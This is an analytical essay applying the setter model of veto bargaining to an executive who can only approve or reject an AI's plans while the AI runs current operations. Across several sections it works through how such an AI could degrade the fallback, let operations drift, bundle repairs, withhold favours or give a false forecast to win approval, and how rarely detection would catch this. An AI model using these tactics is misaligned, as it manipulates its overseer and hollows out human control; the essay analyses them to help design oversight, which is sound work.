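# What a veto over AI-drafted plans is worth when the AI also runs current operations

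## What does a veto secure when someone else writes the proposal?

In the setter model, one party alone writes a proposal and another can only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal developed the model for local budget referendums in the United States in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Later authors have applied it to presidential vetoes and to approvals inside organisations, and the field is now called veto bargaining. In the model, the worse the outcome of a rejection is for the people who must approve, the further a proposal can depart from their wishes and still pass.

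A company has the same structure when an AI system drafts its plans and a human executive can only approve or reject them. No plan takes effect without her consent, but how much her veto protects her depends on what the company does when she rejects a plan, and the AI may be running that as well.

### A school budget and what follows a no

In the original setting, a school board proposes a budget for the coming year and the residents of the district vote on it. The board is the setter, the party that alone decides which proposal goes to a vote. If the residents approve the budget, the district spends the proposed sum. Otherwise, a legal rule determines what it spends; Romer and Rosenthal mention rules that set spending at zero and rules that keep it at the previous year's level. The outcome after a rejection is called the fallback here, and the status quo or the reversion point in other papers.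 Residents who would like a moderate budget cannot wait for someone else to propose one, so they have to compare the board's figure with the fallback.

Each resident has an ideal point, the level of spending she likes best, and likes a budget less the further it lies from that point on either side. (Economists call such preferences single-peaked.) Her acceptance set is every proposal she likes at least as much as the fallback. The board, which in this model knows everyone's preferences, picks the proposal it likes best among those that enough residents would accept.

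Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the setter wants the largest budget that will pass. They had in mind an interested professional such as a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the service should get more money than residents want to spend, so the result does not depend on bad faith. They also considered a setter with an ideal point, a budget above which it wants no further increase, and found that this changes little. If such a setter could pass a budget above its ideal point, it could also pass the ideal point, so it proposes that instead.

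The model also assumes that there is one vote, everybody takes part, and nobody is unsure of anything. Rosenthal (1990) reviewed a decade of extensions in *The Setter Model* and wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that in many applications the setter does not know exactly what the approver would accept, and that it can return with another proposal after a refusal. Both points apply to an executive who works with the same AI system week after week. The simple version is still worth working through because it isolates the effect of the fallback.

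### From the ballot to the executive's desk

The model applies to managers as well as voters. Cameron and McCarty's (2004) survey of the field includes the example of a subordinate who presents a superior with an alternative to current policy, which the superior may take or leave. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga 2026) describes a chief executive who may reject a division manager's investment proposal because she suspects that he passed over projects good for the company in favour of one that enlarges his own empire. The model is simpler with a single approver, whose decision always settles the matter. In a referendum, the setter has to work out whose vote will be decisive, and Romer and Rosenthal show that the answer can change with the fallback.

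Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how organisations survive when the people who make the important decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. They divided a decision into four steps: initiation (drafting proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying out the chosen ones), and monitoring (measuring and rewarding the performance of the people in charge). The same people usually initiate and implement proposals, so Fama and Jensen group these two steps as "decision management". They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesise that such organisations survive because they assign decision management and decision control to different people.

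Here the AI initiates by drafting the plan, and the executive ratifies it. Human staff, an outside contractor or the same AI may then implement it by carrying out the company's operations. If the AI does this, it holds both steps of decision management, initiation and implementation, as a human management team ordinarily does. Fama and Jensen see good reasons for this arrangement in complex organisations, where the people with detailed knowledge of a business are best placed both to propose and to execute.

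A company's board of directors has much more than a veto. It ratifies and monitors decisions, and it can hire and fire the top managers, set their pay and gather information from the managers beneath them. An executive who can only approve or reject an AI's plans has only the power to ratify. The setter model lets us calculate what that power is worth.

Here, an AI system's ideal point means the outcome its proposals tend towards. The mathematics applies whether or not the system wants anything. The tendency might come from training that rewarded growth, or from a vendor that earns more when its client expands. A superintendent's honest belief in schools would enter the equations in the same way.

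### The outcome for every fallback

Suppose the plan sets a single number, the percentage of the company's cash flow that goes into expansion. In this illustration, the executive's ideal point, v, is 40, and the AI's ideal point, a, is 80. The fallback, q, is the percentage that will go into expansion if she rejects the plan. Suppose also that she dislikes departures from 40 equally in either direction, so 30 and 50 are equally bad to her, and that she approves a plan that is exactly as good as the fallback. (Romer and Rosenthal treat ties the same way and call the choice unimportant. Without this assumption, the AI would have to offer a plan slightly better for her than the fallback.)

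If the fallback is 30, it lies 10 points from her ideal of 40, so her acceptance set runs from 30 to 50. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) uses the same test, in which a fully informed vetoer accepts a proposal only if it is at least as close to her ideal point as the fallback is. The AI proposes 50, the acceptable plan nearest to its own ideal of 80. With a fallback of 20, the acceptance set runs from 20 to 60 and the AI proposes 60. With a fallback of 0, it runs from 0 to 80 and the AI can propose its own ideal point. The highest plan she will accept is 2v − q, where v is her ideal point and q is the fallback. The outcome is the smaller of 2v − q and the AI's ideal point, a.

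A fallback above her ideal works differently. If a rejection leaves expansion at 60, she would approve anything between 20 and 60. A plan below 60 would take the company further from 80, so the AI has no reason to propose one, and she refuses every plan above 60. Expansion stays at 60. A fallback of exactly 40 already gives her what she wants, and 40 is the only plan she would approve. If the fallback lies beyond the AI's ideal point, say at 90, a reduction to 80 suits both sides and the AI proposes it. The whole solution is:

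$$x^*(q)=\begin{cases}\min(a,\;2v-q) & \text{if } q<v\\ q & \text{if } v\le q\le a\\ a & \text{if } q>a\end{cases}$$

| Fallback | Plans she would approve | Outcome | Distance from her ideal of 40 | Points the veto saves her, compared with an AI that decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 to 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 only | 40 | 0 | 40 |
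| 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 0 to 90 | 80 | 40 | 0 |

Romer and Rosenthal prove which direction the outcome moves, but they do not write down this formula. Its first line is the standard solution in later work, on a different scale. In the paper on sequential bargaining, Ali and colleagues put the fallback at 0 and the setter's ideal point at 1. The setter then obtains 2v from an approver whose ideal point v is below one half, and 1 from an approver whose ideal point is above it. Rescaling this solution confirms the example, where the fallback is 20 and the executive's ideal lies one third of the way from there to the AI's ideal, so the outcome lies two thirds of the way along, at 60. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) uses the same scale, and the slides for that paper include the case in the second line, where the setter can do no better than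 offer the fallback. The third line, which comes from none of these works, and the last column of the table are new derivations from the same assumptions. The case in the third line cannot arise when the setter always wants more, as in the main model of 1978.

The formula assumes that she minds overspending and underspending equally, and it depends on little else about her preferences. It holds whether her dissatisfaction grows with the distance from 40 or with the square of that distance, because both rank plans in the same order. If she minded overspending twice as much as underspending, then with a fallback of 20 she would accept plans only up to 50, and the AI would get half as far past her ideal as it would if she minded them equally.

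For fallbacks of 0, 20 and 30, the executive ends up exactly as far from 40 as the fallback was. She gains nothing from the agreement, and the AI's side takes all of the benefit. The veto secures her the value of the fallback, which she can always get by saying no, whatever the AI proposes or aims at. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) contains a version of this guarantee for parties who meet repeatedly, in which a party that vetoes in any round receives its veto payoff whatever the others do. The guarantee holds even against a setter who knows her preferences perfectly, but it only sets a minimum, which depends on the value of the fallback.

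She can do better than the floor, though the veto is then not the cause. With a fallback of 90 she ends 40 points from her ideal when a refusal would have left her 50 points away, because the AI wanted a reduction too. Or suppose that the AI's ideal point were 50 in place of 80. A fallback of 0 would then lead to a plan of 50, only 10 points from her ideal, and she would owe this to the AI's moderate lean. For the veto itself the natural comparison is a company in which the AI decides alone and simply sets expansion at a. The executive would then be a − v away from her ideal, 40 points in the example. With the veto she is away by the smaller of that distance and her distance from the fallback. So the veto improves her position by

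$$\max\{0,\;(a-v)-|q-v|\}$$

measured in percentage points. At a fallback of 0 this is zero. An executive who must approve every plan then gets the same expansion budget as one whom nobody consults. At a fallback of 40 the veto is worth the full 40 points. Fallbacks of 20 and 60 give it equal value, and both end with 60 per cent of cash flow in expansion, in the one case through a plan she signs and in the other without any change of plan.

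She does not use the veto in any of these cases. Ali and colleagues note in the slides for their sequential-bargaining paper that a setter with complete information tailors the proposal to what the approver will accept, so no vetoes occur, although the approver's ideal point still affects the outcome. An outsider who saw only approvals could not tell whether the fallback was 30 or 0, or whether the AI shared her aims.

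### Why a lower fallback produces a larger budget

Romer and Rosenthal state the general result as their Proposition 2. Take two possible fallbacks, both below the spending level that the median resident likes best, and let the same tax structure finance the fallback and any proposal. The lower fallback then leads to an approved budget at least as large as the higher one does. (If the fallback already lies at or above the median ideal, no larger budget can win a majority and the setter is stuck with it, which matches the second line of the formula.)

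The proof does not assume that preferences are symmetric around their peak. Suppose the fallback drops from 30 to 20, and consider a resident who would have voted for 50 against 30. Since she prefers 50 to 30 and her preferences have a single peak, that peak must lie above 30. Spending of 20 is even further below her peak, so she likes it less than 30 and still votes for 50. The setter therefore loses no votes when the fallback drops, and it may gain enough to pass a larger proposal.

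They conclude from this, in a result they call seemingly perverse, that a large majority of residents may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them than if it needs their approval for every dollar. If no tax can be raised without a vote, nothing can be spent without one either, so the setter can make residents choose between its proposal and no service at all. The same applies to the executive. If she insists on approving every cent of expansion, so that rejecting a plan means no expansion, she ends up with 80 per cent of cash flow going into it. If she gives up formal authority over the first 30 per cent, letting it go into expansion automatically, and votes only on changes, she ends up with 50 per cent, which is 30 points closer to what she wants.

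A 1976 Senate bill would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years, along with a review that started from zero. Its supporters wanted to end programmes that had outlived their purpose. Romer and Rosenthal warned that for programmes a majority wanted to keep, zero-base review might strengthen the agencies, and zero-base budgeting even more so, because an agency that controls the proposal benefits when the alternative to its budget is closure. They thought the danger was greatest where congressional committees had too many reviews to examine each one closely. They concluded that for important areas of spending, a fallback above zero would restrain budgets better, as long as agencies controlled the agenda.

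They acknowledged that the passage extrapolates beyond their formal structure, and the article contains no data on zero-base budgeting. The reform can still be defended for a legislature that really is willing to close a programme. Its ideal point is near zero, so zero is an excellent fallback. The warning applies to approvers who want the activity to continue at a moderate level, such as an executive whose ideal is 40.

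### A fallback outside the setter's control

All of these results compare fallbacks that the setter does not choose. Romer and Rosenthal write that the rule behind the fallback is "generally specified by law, and is not subject to the setter's control", which fairly described their cases. In Oregon, for instance, state law tied the amount a school district could raise without a vote to a historical base that no board could change. They did notice that an agency "may well prefer" a rule that makes the fallback fairly low. But the agency would still have to persuade a legislature to enact such a rule.

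When a company rejects a plan, a statute rarely sets the fallback. The company carries on with its current operations, which depend on daily decisions about staffing, prices and maintenance. The fallback is therefore a product of what Fama and Jensen call implementation. A human division manager who drafts the plans and runs the division already has some influence over it, so the gap in the 1978 assumptions existed before AI. The gap widens if one system takes over both the drafting and most of the daily operations.

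Gradual disempowerment is a process in which people hand over one function after another to AI systems, usually for sensible reasons, until they no longer have the influence they would need to reverse it. It is slower than the risks that much writing about AI deals with, such as cyberattacks and other deliberate misuse, or an autonomous system taking some abrupt and harmful action. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, models the process using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into decisions. The model tracks decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a question between them. A coalition is minimal if it would lose that power if any member left. At the end point of the process, a single minimal coalition is decisive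 for every choice.

Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways in which AI reduces human agency. Humans can disappear from decision-making roles, AI systems can acquire decision-making power of their own, and AI systems can exercise agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux explains that an AI with agenda control casts no vote but shapes the options that people see, and they never learn of the options it left out.

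The executive with a veto sees the AI's plan clearly but still has little say in it, because the AI controls the agenda. Moving the company away from the fallback takes both the AI's proposal and her consent, so the minimal coalition for any new plan is the two of them. This is true both at a fallback of 40, where she gets everything she wants, and at a fallback of 0, where the AI does. Counts of who belongs to which coalition, one of the metrics Moon and Boudreaux propose, would not by themselves distinguish the two cases. The interview also lists the rate at which humans override AI recommendations among the trends to watch, but in the setter model with full information that rate is zero at every fallback. These inferences from the 1978 model are not reasons against measuring either quantity, since real executives face uncertainty and do refuse plans. They do suggest that an audit of human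 control should cover what happens after a refusal as well as how often refusals occur.

Each part of the argument is already in print: a setter whose power grows as the fallback gets worse, managers who both propose and operate, and AI systems that control agendas. A narrow search of recent preprints found no paper that combines them to argue that an AI can weaken a veto over its own plans by running current operations, though one may exist. Unless one turns up, the application to AI is best read as a derivation from Romer and Rosenthal's assumptions, with no experimental support of its own. The closest paper in the search was *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), in which language models play three representatives, each instructed to get the most for its own constituency. Only one of them, the setter, makes the final offer, and then all three vote on it. The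 rules of the game fix the fallback, much as state law did for a school board in Oregon.

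## What changes when the AI that writes the plan also runs the fallback?

Even recent veto models tend to take the fallback as given. When Ali and colleagues restate the 1978 model in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, a veto still results in a policy of 0, whatever the proposer did beforehand.

That assumption fails for an AI-run status quo, a fallback that consists of operations run by the same AI that proposes the plan. The AI can then get more expansion than the executive wants in two ways. It can worsen the fallback, so that she approves plans further from her ideal. Or it can let operations drift towards its own ideal, in which case it doesn't need a plan.

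### Two routes past the veto

In the expansion example, the executive's ideal is 40 per cent and the AI's is 80. With a fallback of 30, she approves nothing above 50. Suppose the AI, while running operations, lets the lease on a new site lapse and moves the people preparing the opening to other work. A refusal would then leave expansion at 10, and she would approve a plan for as much as 70. She still has the right to refuse, but she approves because she wants some expansion and refusing would now leave her with almost none.

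Drift, by contrast, happens through routine decisions. Suppose expansion already takes 50 per cent. The AI renews contracts on longer terms, orders stock for a larger network and fills vacancies with people who work on growth. Each decision is within its existing authority, and together they raise expansion's share to 60 and eventually 80 per cent. The executive has neither approved nor rejected anything. At 80 she would gladly sign a plan to go back to 40, but only the AI can write one, and it has no reason to.

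A well-known example of drift in politics is a minimum wage that the law sets in dollars and inflation erodes. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) takes this example from the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson. Employers gain what low-paid workers lose, so the two sides' representatives cannot agree on a bill to restore the wage, and it stays at the eroded level. No setter controls the inflation in this example, but an AI that runs operations could cause the drift itself.

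### What it costs to move the fallback

Moving the fallback probably has drawbacks for the AI. The vendor may earn less while operations run badly, or human staff may object. Suppose that each point of movement, in either direction, is as bad for the AI as losing k points of outcome.

If the AI left operations alone at a fallback of 30, it would obtain 50. Each point by which it lowers the fallback raises the highest plan she will accept by one point. If k is below 1, lowering the fallback is worthwhile all the way to 0, where she accepts 80. The AI then gains 30 points and loses 30k. Drifting up to 80 would bring the same gain, but the AI would lose 50k, because operations would have to move 50 points, passing through 40, the fallback at which the AI does worst.

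The comparison reverses when the fallback is at 50, because drifting to 80 costs 30k, less than the 50k cost of worsening to 0. When the fallback is at the executive's ideal of 40, the two cost the same.

| Fallback at the start | Outcome if the AI leaves it alone | Gain from reaching 80 | Cost of worsening to 0 | Cost of drifting to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 20k | 60k |
| 30 | 50 | 30 | 30k | 50k |
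| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40k | 40k |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 50k | 30k |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 60k | 20k |

On the cheaper route the cost is always k times the gain. With v for her ideal point and a for the AI's, and for any starting fallback between 0 and 80, the AI's net gain is

$$(1-k)\,\big[(a-v)-|q-v|\big]$$

The expression in square brackets also equals the veto's value to the executive, compared with letting the AI decide alone. So the AI can gain the most from moving the fallback when the veto protects her best. It can gain 40 points in a company whose operations already suit the executive perfectly, but only 20 in one with a fallback of 20.

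The sharp threshold at k = 1 comes from assuming that the AI loses the same amount for every point it moves the fallback. If larger movements lose it disproportionately more, the AI moves the fallback only part of the way. Suppose it loses d²/40 by moving the fallback d points. It then loses almost nothing on the first few points and stops after 20, where it would lose as much from one more point as it would gain. Starting from 30, it would lower the fallback to 10 and obtain 70. With losses of this kind, the AI always gains from some movement, so making the fallback harder to move reduces the problem without removing it.

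Worsening, unlike drift, works only if a refusal would really leave the company at 0, the level of expansion farthest from the AI's ideal of 80. If the AI could still change operations after the refusal, it would move them back up, and an executive who foresaw this would have no reason to fear 0. The threat therefore requires damage that the AI cannot quickly undo, such as a lapsed lease or the loss of staff. But foreseeing the AI's move helps her little if k is below 1 and the AI can drift to 80 after a refusal. Refusing then leads to 80 anyway, so she may as well approve a plan for 80 now, and the AI gets its ideal point without having moved the fallback at all. The outcome in this version depends on how far the AI's operating authority extends after she refuses.

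### When a refusal also lowers quality

A refusal can affect more than the size of the expansion budget. Deliveries might slow down, or old software might go without support. Suppose that refusing brings a loss of quality as bad for the executive as L further points of distance from her ideal, and that an approved plan avoids the loss. She then accepts any plan within |q − 40| + L of her ideal. With a fallback of exactly 40 and a loss of 15, the AI obtains 55. For any fallback up to the AI's own ideal point, the outcome is

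$$x^*=\min\big(a,\;v+|q-v|+L\big)$$

and each point of L takes one point off the value of her veto until nothing is left.

The AI can use a loss of quality in more situations than a change in the expansion share. A loss works whether the fallback is above or below her ideal. With a fallback of 50 and no loss, she would accept no plan that the AI prefers to the fallback, but with a loss of 15 the AI obtains 65. A loss also has no natural limit, whereas the expansion share cannot go below 0. If her ideal were 30, cutting the fallback to 0 would get the AI only to 60, and adding a loss of 20 would get it to 80.

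How fast the leverage grows depends on her preferences. The formula counts distance and quality in the same units. If her dissatisfaction grows instead with the square of the distance, the AI needs a loss of 1,600 units to move her from 40 to 80, but only 400 to move her to 60. A quarter of the loss moves her half as far, so the first units of loss have the largest effect.

L measures a gap, so better plans can also widen it. *Policy-Development Monopolies* (2018) models an actor, such as an agency or a well-funded interest group, that alone can develop high-quality proposals. Such an actor can write proposals that serve itself well and leave few benefits to the people who enact them. An AI that drafts far better plans than anyone else in the company would have the same advantage even if it left current operations untouched.

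Proposition 1 of Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 article gives the general result. It compares two fallbacks, under each of which the setter can still pass a proposal it prefers to the fallback. If every resident likes one fallback at least as much as the other, and someone strictly prefers it, then the budget residents approve against the worse fallback is at least as large as the one they approve against the better. As in the proof for a lower fallback, the setter loses no votes when the fallback gets worse. The comparison depends on how much residents like each fallback, not on how much money it spends, so it also covers a loss of quality.

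Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. It would have to destroy the old bridge to build the new one, and residents would pay through a special assessment. In their example, which has three voters, the voters approve less spending on the new bridge when the old one is better. If the old bridge is good enough, the voters approve no new bridge at all. If it is bad enough, they approve more than any of the three wants to spend. In standard cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one, provided that a new bridge is worth building.

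The example takes the condition of the old bridge as given. If the same department also maintains that bridge, every repair reduces the size of the replacement that voters will pay for, and thorough enough repairs would mean no replacement. A department that wants a large bridge therefore has a reason to spend its maintenance money elsewhere. It doesn't have to damage anything, and residents who see the rust may find it hard to tell whether it results from strategy or a tight budget. But the department risks having to operate a bad bridge if the vote fails, and k includes that risk.

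### Decay as a threat

A fallback can get worse even if nobody neglects it. Callander and Martin use the term "policy decay" for the way a law or programme works less well as the world around it changes, as when cars spread through cities whose traffic rules were not written for them. In their 2016 model, a proposer and a voter disagree about a policy's ideological position but both want its quality to be high. The policy starts at the voter's ideal point, and its quality falls at a steady rate. The proposer could offer to restore the quality and change nothing else, which would help both sides. He does better by also moving the position towards his own ideal, as far as he can without leaving the voter worse off than she would be with the decayed policy.

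Suppose the decay in the running example is worth 5 points per quarter. The fallback starts at 40. In the first quarter the executive accepts a plan for 45, because refusing would mean losing 5 points of quality. The current position is now 45, and in the second quarter she accepts a plan for 50. After eight quarters expansion stands at 80, and she has signed eight plans, each at least as good for her at the time as refusing.

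Looking ahead does not protect her. If she refused every plan, the accumulated loss would reach 40 points after eight quarters, and from then on holding out would be no better for her than accepting 80. An AI that foresees this can offer her, at each earlier stage, a plan that is just as good for her as continuing to refuse. Callander and Martin prove that policy also reaches the proposer's ideal point when the players are far-sighted, and that it does so at the same speed when quality enters preferences additively, as it does here. With quadratic preferences, both sides would be better off with one fixed compromise, but they cannot reach it because the proposer cannot commit to stop asking for more once the voter has conceded.

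In the basic version of the model, the decay never happens because each new policy removes it before anyone feels it, but the prospect of decay is enough to change the outcome. An executive could therefore have excellent operations for two years and still lose the whole 40 points. An inspector looking for damage to current operations would find none, because the change is in what would happen after a refusal.

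Nobody in Callander and Martin's model causes the decay or controls its speed. An AI that both runs operations and drafts plans has a further choice, which follows from their logic although they do not discuss it. When something needs repair, the AI can fix it as routine maintenance or include the repair in the next plan, together with the expansion. If the plan bundles a software upgrade with three new warehouses, vetoing it to stop the warehouses also leaves the old software in place. This may be the easiest way to worsen a fallback, because the AI only has to decide which items need approval. An AI might do this without a strategic reason, perhaps because it learned from plans in which human managers did the same.

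It also matters who notices the decay first. Callander and Martin study a voter who learns of each new decay before the proposer does, as they think a president might through the agencies. The proposer then has to guess what she will accept, so it demands less and is sometimes refused, and the voter ends up at least as well off as under full information. When the proposer sees decay first, the outcome stays close to what it would be under full information. An AI that runs operations will usually see decay first, so an executive who hands it the operations also loses the advantage of an informed voter.

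The result is less one-sided if the setter can lose its position. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025) assumes that voters blame the party in power when a problem remains unsolved. In its main case, a setter that fails to remove decay loses the right to propose. When decay is small, the setter then offers a policy closer to the opponent's ideal than the current policy is, because keeping the position is worth more than one good outcome. When decay is large, the setter gains as before. The power to propose remains valuable on average.

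In an earlier version of that paper, Callander and Martin (2024) quote President Trump's advice to "let ObamaCare fail" before agreeing on a new healthcare plan. The remark shows that a politician with proposal power can think in these terms. Callander and Martin doubt that the strategy would have worked if the opposition could obstruct and take over the agenda. The executive's equivalent of that power would be a credible readiness to take the drafting away from the AI if operations deteriorate. She would need to attribute the deterioration to the AI, and the model assumes that voters make the corresponding attribution.

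### Rewards and punishments outside the plan

So far the executive has compared a plan with what happens if she rejects it. Dahm and Glazer (2015, *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*) argue that Romer and Rosenthal underestimate the setter's power because their model ignores its ability to punish opponents afterwards. A setter that will also write the next proposal can use it to reward support for the current one.

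Dahm and Glazer (2012), in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose*, give a numerical example. A setter serves for two periods and in each can propose to tax 100 districts $10,000 apiece. In the second period it pays $10,001 to each of 51 legislators, who therefore approve, and keeps the rest. In the first period it proposes to keep the entire million, and warns that anyone who votes no will not be among the 51 paid later. If a legislator expects the other 99 to vote yes, her own vote cannot stop the proposal. Voting no would lose her $10,000 in the second period, while voting yes gives her a 51 per cent chance of being paid and reduces her expected loss in that period to $4,899.49. Everyone voting yes is therefore an equilibrium, even though the first-period policy costs each of them $10,000 and gives them nothing.

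The argument does not carry over directly to a single executive, because it relies on legislators whose individual votes don't change the outcome. Dahm and Glazer show that the more likely a legislator's vote is to be decisive, the more the setter has to offer for it. They also note that the mechanism fails if the second period requires unanimity, since the setter cannot exclude anyone whose vote it needs, and it always needs the vote of a sole approver. But they add that the mechanism can work again through any scarce resource that the setter controls and the approver values, such as invitations to the White House or help with fundraising. In another variant, the setter is too busy to help everyone and serves its past supporters first.

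An AI that runs operations controls resources of this kind. It decides whose request to handle first and which of the executive's own projects gets the scarce engineering time. If she expects a refusal to lose her favours worth R points, she counts R just as she would a loss of quality, and with a fallback of 40 she would approve a plan for 40 + R. As in Dahm and Glazer, the threat to withhold favours is credible because the setter loses nothing by favouring one claimant over another.

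However, swaying a lone approver takes much larger favours than swaying a voter in a legislature. Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911, had a reputation as a tyrant although he did not consistently punish his opponents. Dahm and Glazer can explain this because small or rare penalties are enough when no single vote decides the outcome. To move a lone executive from 40 to 80 by favours alone, the AI would have to control favours worth 40 points to her. Dahm and Glazer's argument applies much more directly if a plan needs a majority among several department heads, so a company that replaces one approver with a committee may make small favours more powerful.

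All of this depends on the setter having discretion in the second period. When Dahm and Glazer let the first-period policy also bind the second period, as with an entitlement programme, the setter has nothing left to withhold, so its threat disappears.

### What if the AI runs operations well?

The strongest objection to the claim, based on the same formula, is that giving operations to the AI that writes the plans can make the executive's veto far stronger. An AI that runs operations well by her own standard keeps the fallback close to 40 and the loss of quality close to zero, which is when her veto is worth most. Suppose that human staff would leave her with a fallback of 20 and a loss of 10 if she refused a plan. The AI could then get 70 approved. If an AI operator brings the fallback to 38 and removes the loss, the highest plan she will accept is 42.

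Callander and Martin's 2016 paper supports the objection. They point out that bureaucrats with the power to repair decayed policies would deprive the setter of its leverage. They suggest this is one reason the design of American agencies is so cumbersome, since a setter gains from an agency that cannot adapt. If the AI operator reliably makes repairs without waiting for a plan, it would deprive the setter of leverage in the same way.

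The objection correctly rules out the claim that an AI-run status quo always weakens the veto, but it assumes that operations will stay good, which is the point in dispute. The formula for the net gain shows that an AI whose ideal is 80 has the strongest incentive to move the fallback when operations suit her perfectly. Good operations therefore last only if the AI would lose more than it gains by moving them, or if its operating decisions follow her aims even where its plans do not. The second possibility is realistic enough. A developer who trains an AI to keep operations exactly as instructed might never correct a lean towards growth in the plans it drafts.

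The objection holds fully only if running operations "well" includes protecting everything the executive would want to protect by refusing a plan. Operating targets usually concern things like cost, delivery times and reliability. An AI can meet every one of them while the share of cash flow that goes into expansion drifts from 40 to 60 percent. The company would look well run to her, and by most of her measures it would be.

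A rough calculation shows how confident she would need to be. Suppose that a faithful AI operator gives her a fallback of 40, where the veto is worth 40 points, and that a self-serving one brings the veto's value down to nothing. If human-run operations would give her a fallback of 20, with a veto worth 20 points, handing them to the AI helps her on average when the chance of a faithful operator exceeds one half. If human-run operations would give her a fallback of 30, the veto is already worth 30 points, and the chance has to exceed three quarters. A company with poor operations has less to lose by the change. (This assumes that she cares only about the average; an executive who fears the worst case would ask for more.)

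The claim therefore holds only if three conditions are met together. First, the AI's plans must lean away from what she wants, or operations must drift for some other reason. If the AI's ideal point is 45, she would lose only 5 points even if it completely controlled the fallback. Second, moving the fallback must be easy for the AI, with k below 1 in the simplest case. Third, she must have no good outside option, because she could otherwise compare the plan with that option instead of the fallback.

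Detection also protects the executive, but less than one might expect. Suppose the fallback starts at 30, so the AI can gain 30 points by moving it to 0, and k is 0.2. If she has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the change in time and restoring the old fallback, the AI still expects to gain 21 points from the move and lose only 6 by making it. The move stops being worthwhile only if discovery also brings a penalty of more than 50 points. Without a penalty, she would have to notice and reverse at least 80 per cent of such changes to remove the AI's net gain. A drift of half a point a month, or a repair delayed until the next plan, would be hard to notice that reliably.

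## What if the AI controls only what the executive believes about the fallback?

To worsen the fallback, the AI has to damage operations, which may harm its own interests. A false forecast of what would follow a refusal can have the same effect on the executive without harming the AI. Suppose that human staff run operations and the AI cannot change them, but only the AI knows what would happen if the executive refused a plan. In the 1978 model every voter knows the fallback, whereas the executive has to judge plans against what she believes it to be.

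### A false report of 15

The executive's ideal is still 40 and the AI's is 80. Refusing would leave expansion at 35, but the AI reports that it would leave it at 15. If the executive knew the truth, she would approve nothing above 45. If she believes the report completely, she expects a refusal to leave expansion 25 points from her ideal, so she approves a plan for 65.

Now suppose she half believes it and thinks 15 and 35 are equally likely. A refusal would leave her 25 or 5 points from her ideal, an average of 15, so she approves plans up to 55.

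| What she believes a refusal would leave | Plan she approves | Distance from her ideal of 40 | Value to her of an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (the truth) | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 or 35, equal odds | 55 | 15 | 10 |
| 15 | 65 | 25 | 20 |

When the executive is unsure of the fallback, it matters whether her dissatisfaction grows with the distance from 40 or with the square of that distance, though it made no difference when she knew the fallback. If it grows with the square, the half-believing executive would approve up to 58, because she gives extra weight to the chance of ending up 25 points away. The AI can therefore gain from her uncertainty even if she never accepts its figure.

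An independent forecast of 35 is worth the same to the executive whether it arrives before or after the AI writes its plan, because she ends up 5 points from her ideal either way. If it arrives before, the AI proposes 45 and gets it. If it arrives after, she refuses the plan for 65 and expansion stays at 35, which is 10 points worse for the AI. An AI that suspects she may check has to weigh this loss against what it could gain by exaggerating. If it cannot return with a second plan and values every point equally, exaggerating to a fully trusting executive benefits it only while the chance of a check is below two thirds. With the half-believing executive, the limit is one half, because the AI has less to gain.

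The forecast doesn't have to be exact. A forecast of 30 would still be worth 15 of the 20 points. A forecast of 38, which is slightly too high, would lose her nothing, since she would refuse the plan for 45 and end up at 35, which is just as close to her ideal.

### What she can infer from an ambitious plan

A sceptical executive would notice that the AI benefits from a report of 15 whether or not it is true. She would therefore ignore the report and ask what the plan reveals about the fallback. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) extends the setter model to this situation. Only the setter knows what happens if the proposal fails, so voters can learn something about that from the proposal, and the setter takes this into account when choosing what to propose.

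The following example uses Banks's assumptions, but its numbers and steps are new. Suppose the fallback is 15, 35 or 60, and the executive considers the three equally likely. If she knew which it was, the outcome would be 65, 45 or 60 respectively.

The executive cannot treat a plan for 65 as proof that the fallback is 15. If she did, she would approve it, and the AI would then propose 65 whatever the fallback was. She would therefore learn nothing about the fallback from the plan. She refuses it because refusal leaves her 16.7 points from her ideal on average, compared with 25 under the plan.

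If the AI instead proposes a plan below 60, she can conclude that the fallback is 15 or 35, because an AI with a fallback of 60 would never propose one. As long as both are equally likely, refusing leaves her 15 points from her ideal on average, so she approves plans up to 55. The AI proposes 55 in both cases.

If the AI asks for 58, the executive should infer that refusing would leave 35, and refuse. Asking for more than 55 risks a refusal, which would lose the AI 40 points if the fallback were 15 but only 20 if it were 35, so the AI has more reason to gamble when the fallback is better. If the AI asks for more than 60, the AI with the most reason to gamble is one with a fallback of 60, which loses nothing if she refuses. An ambitious plan is therefore evidence that refusing is fairly safe, although the AI would like her to believe the opposite.

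Compared with a known fallback, secrecy gains the AI 10 points when the true fallback is 35 and loses it 10 when the true fallback is 15. The executive may do better still. If she takes every plan above 45 as a sign that the fallback is 35, the AI has to settle for 45 in both cases, and her reading remains consistent with how the AI behaves. The assumptions alone do not determine whether the plan will be 45, 55 or something in between.

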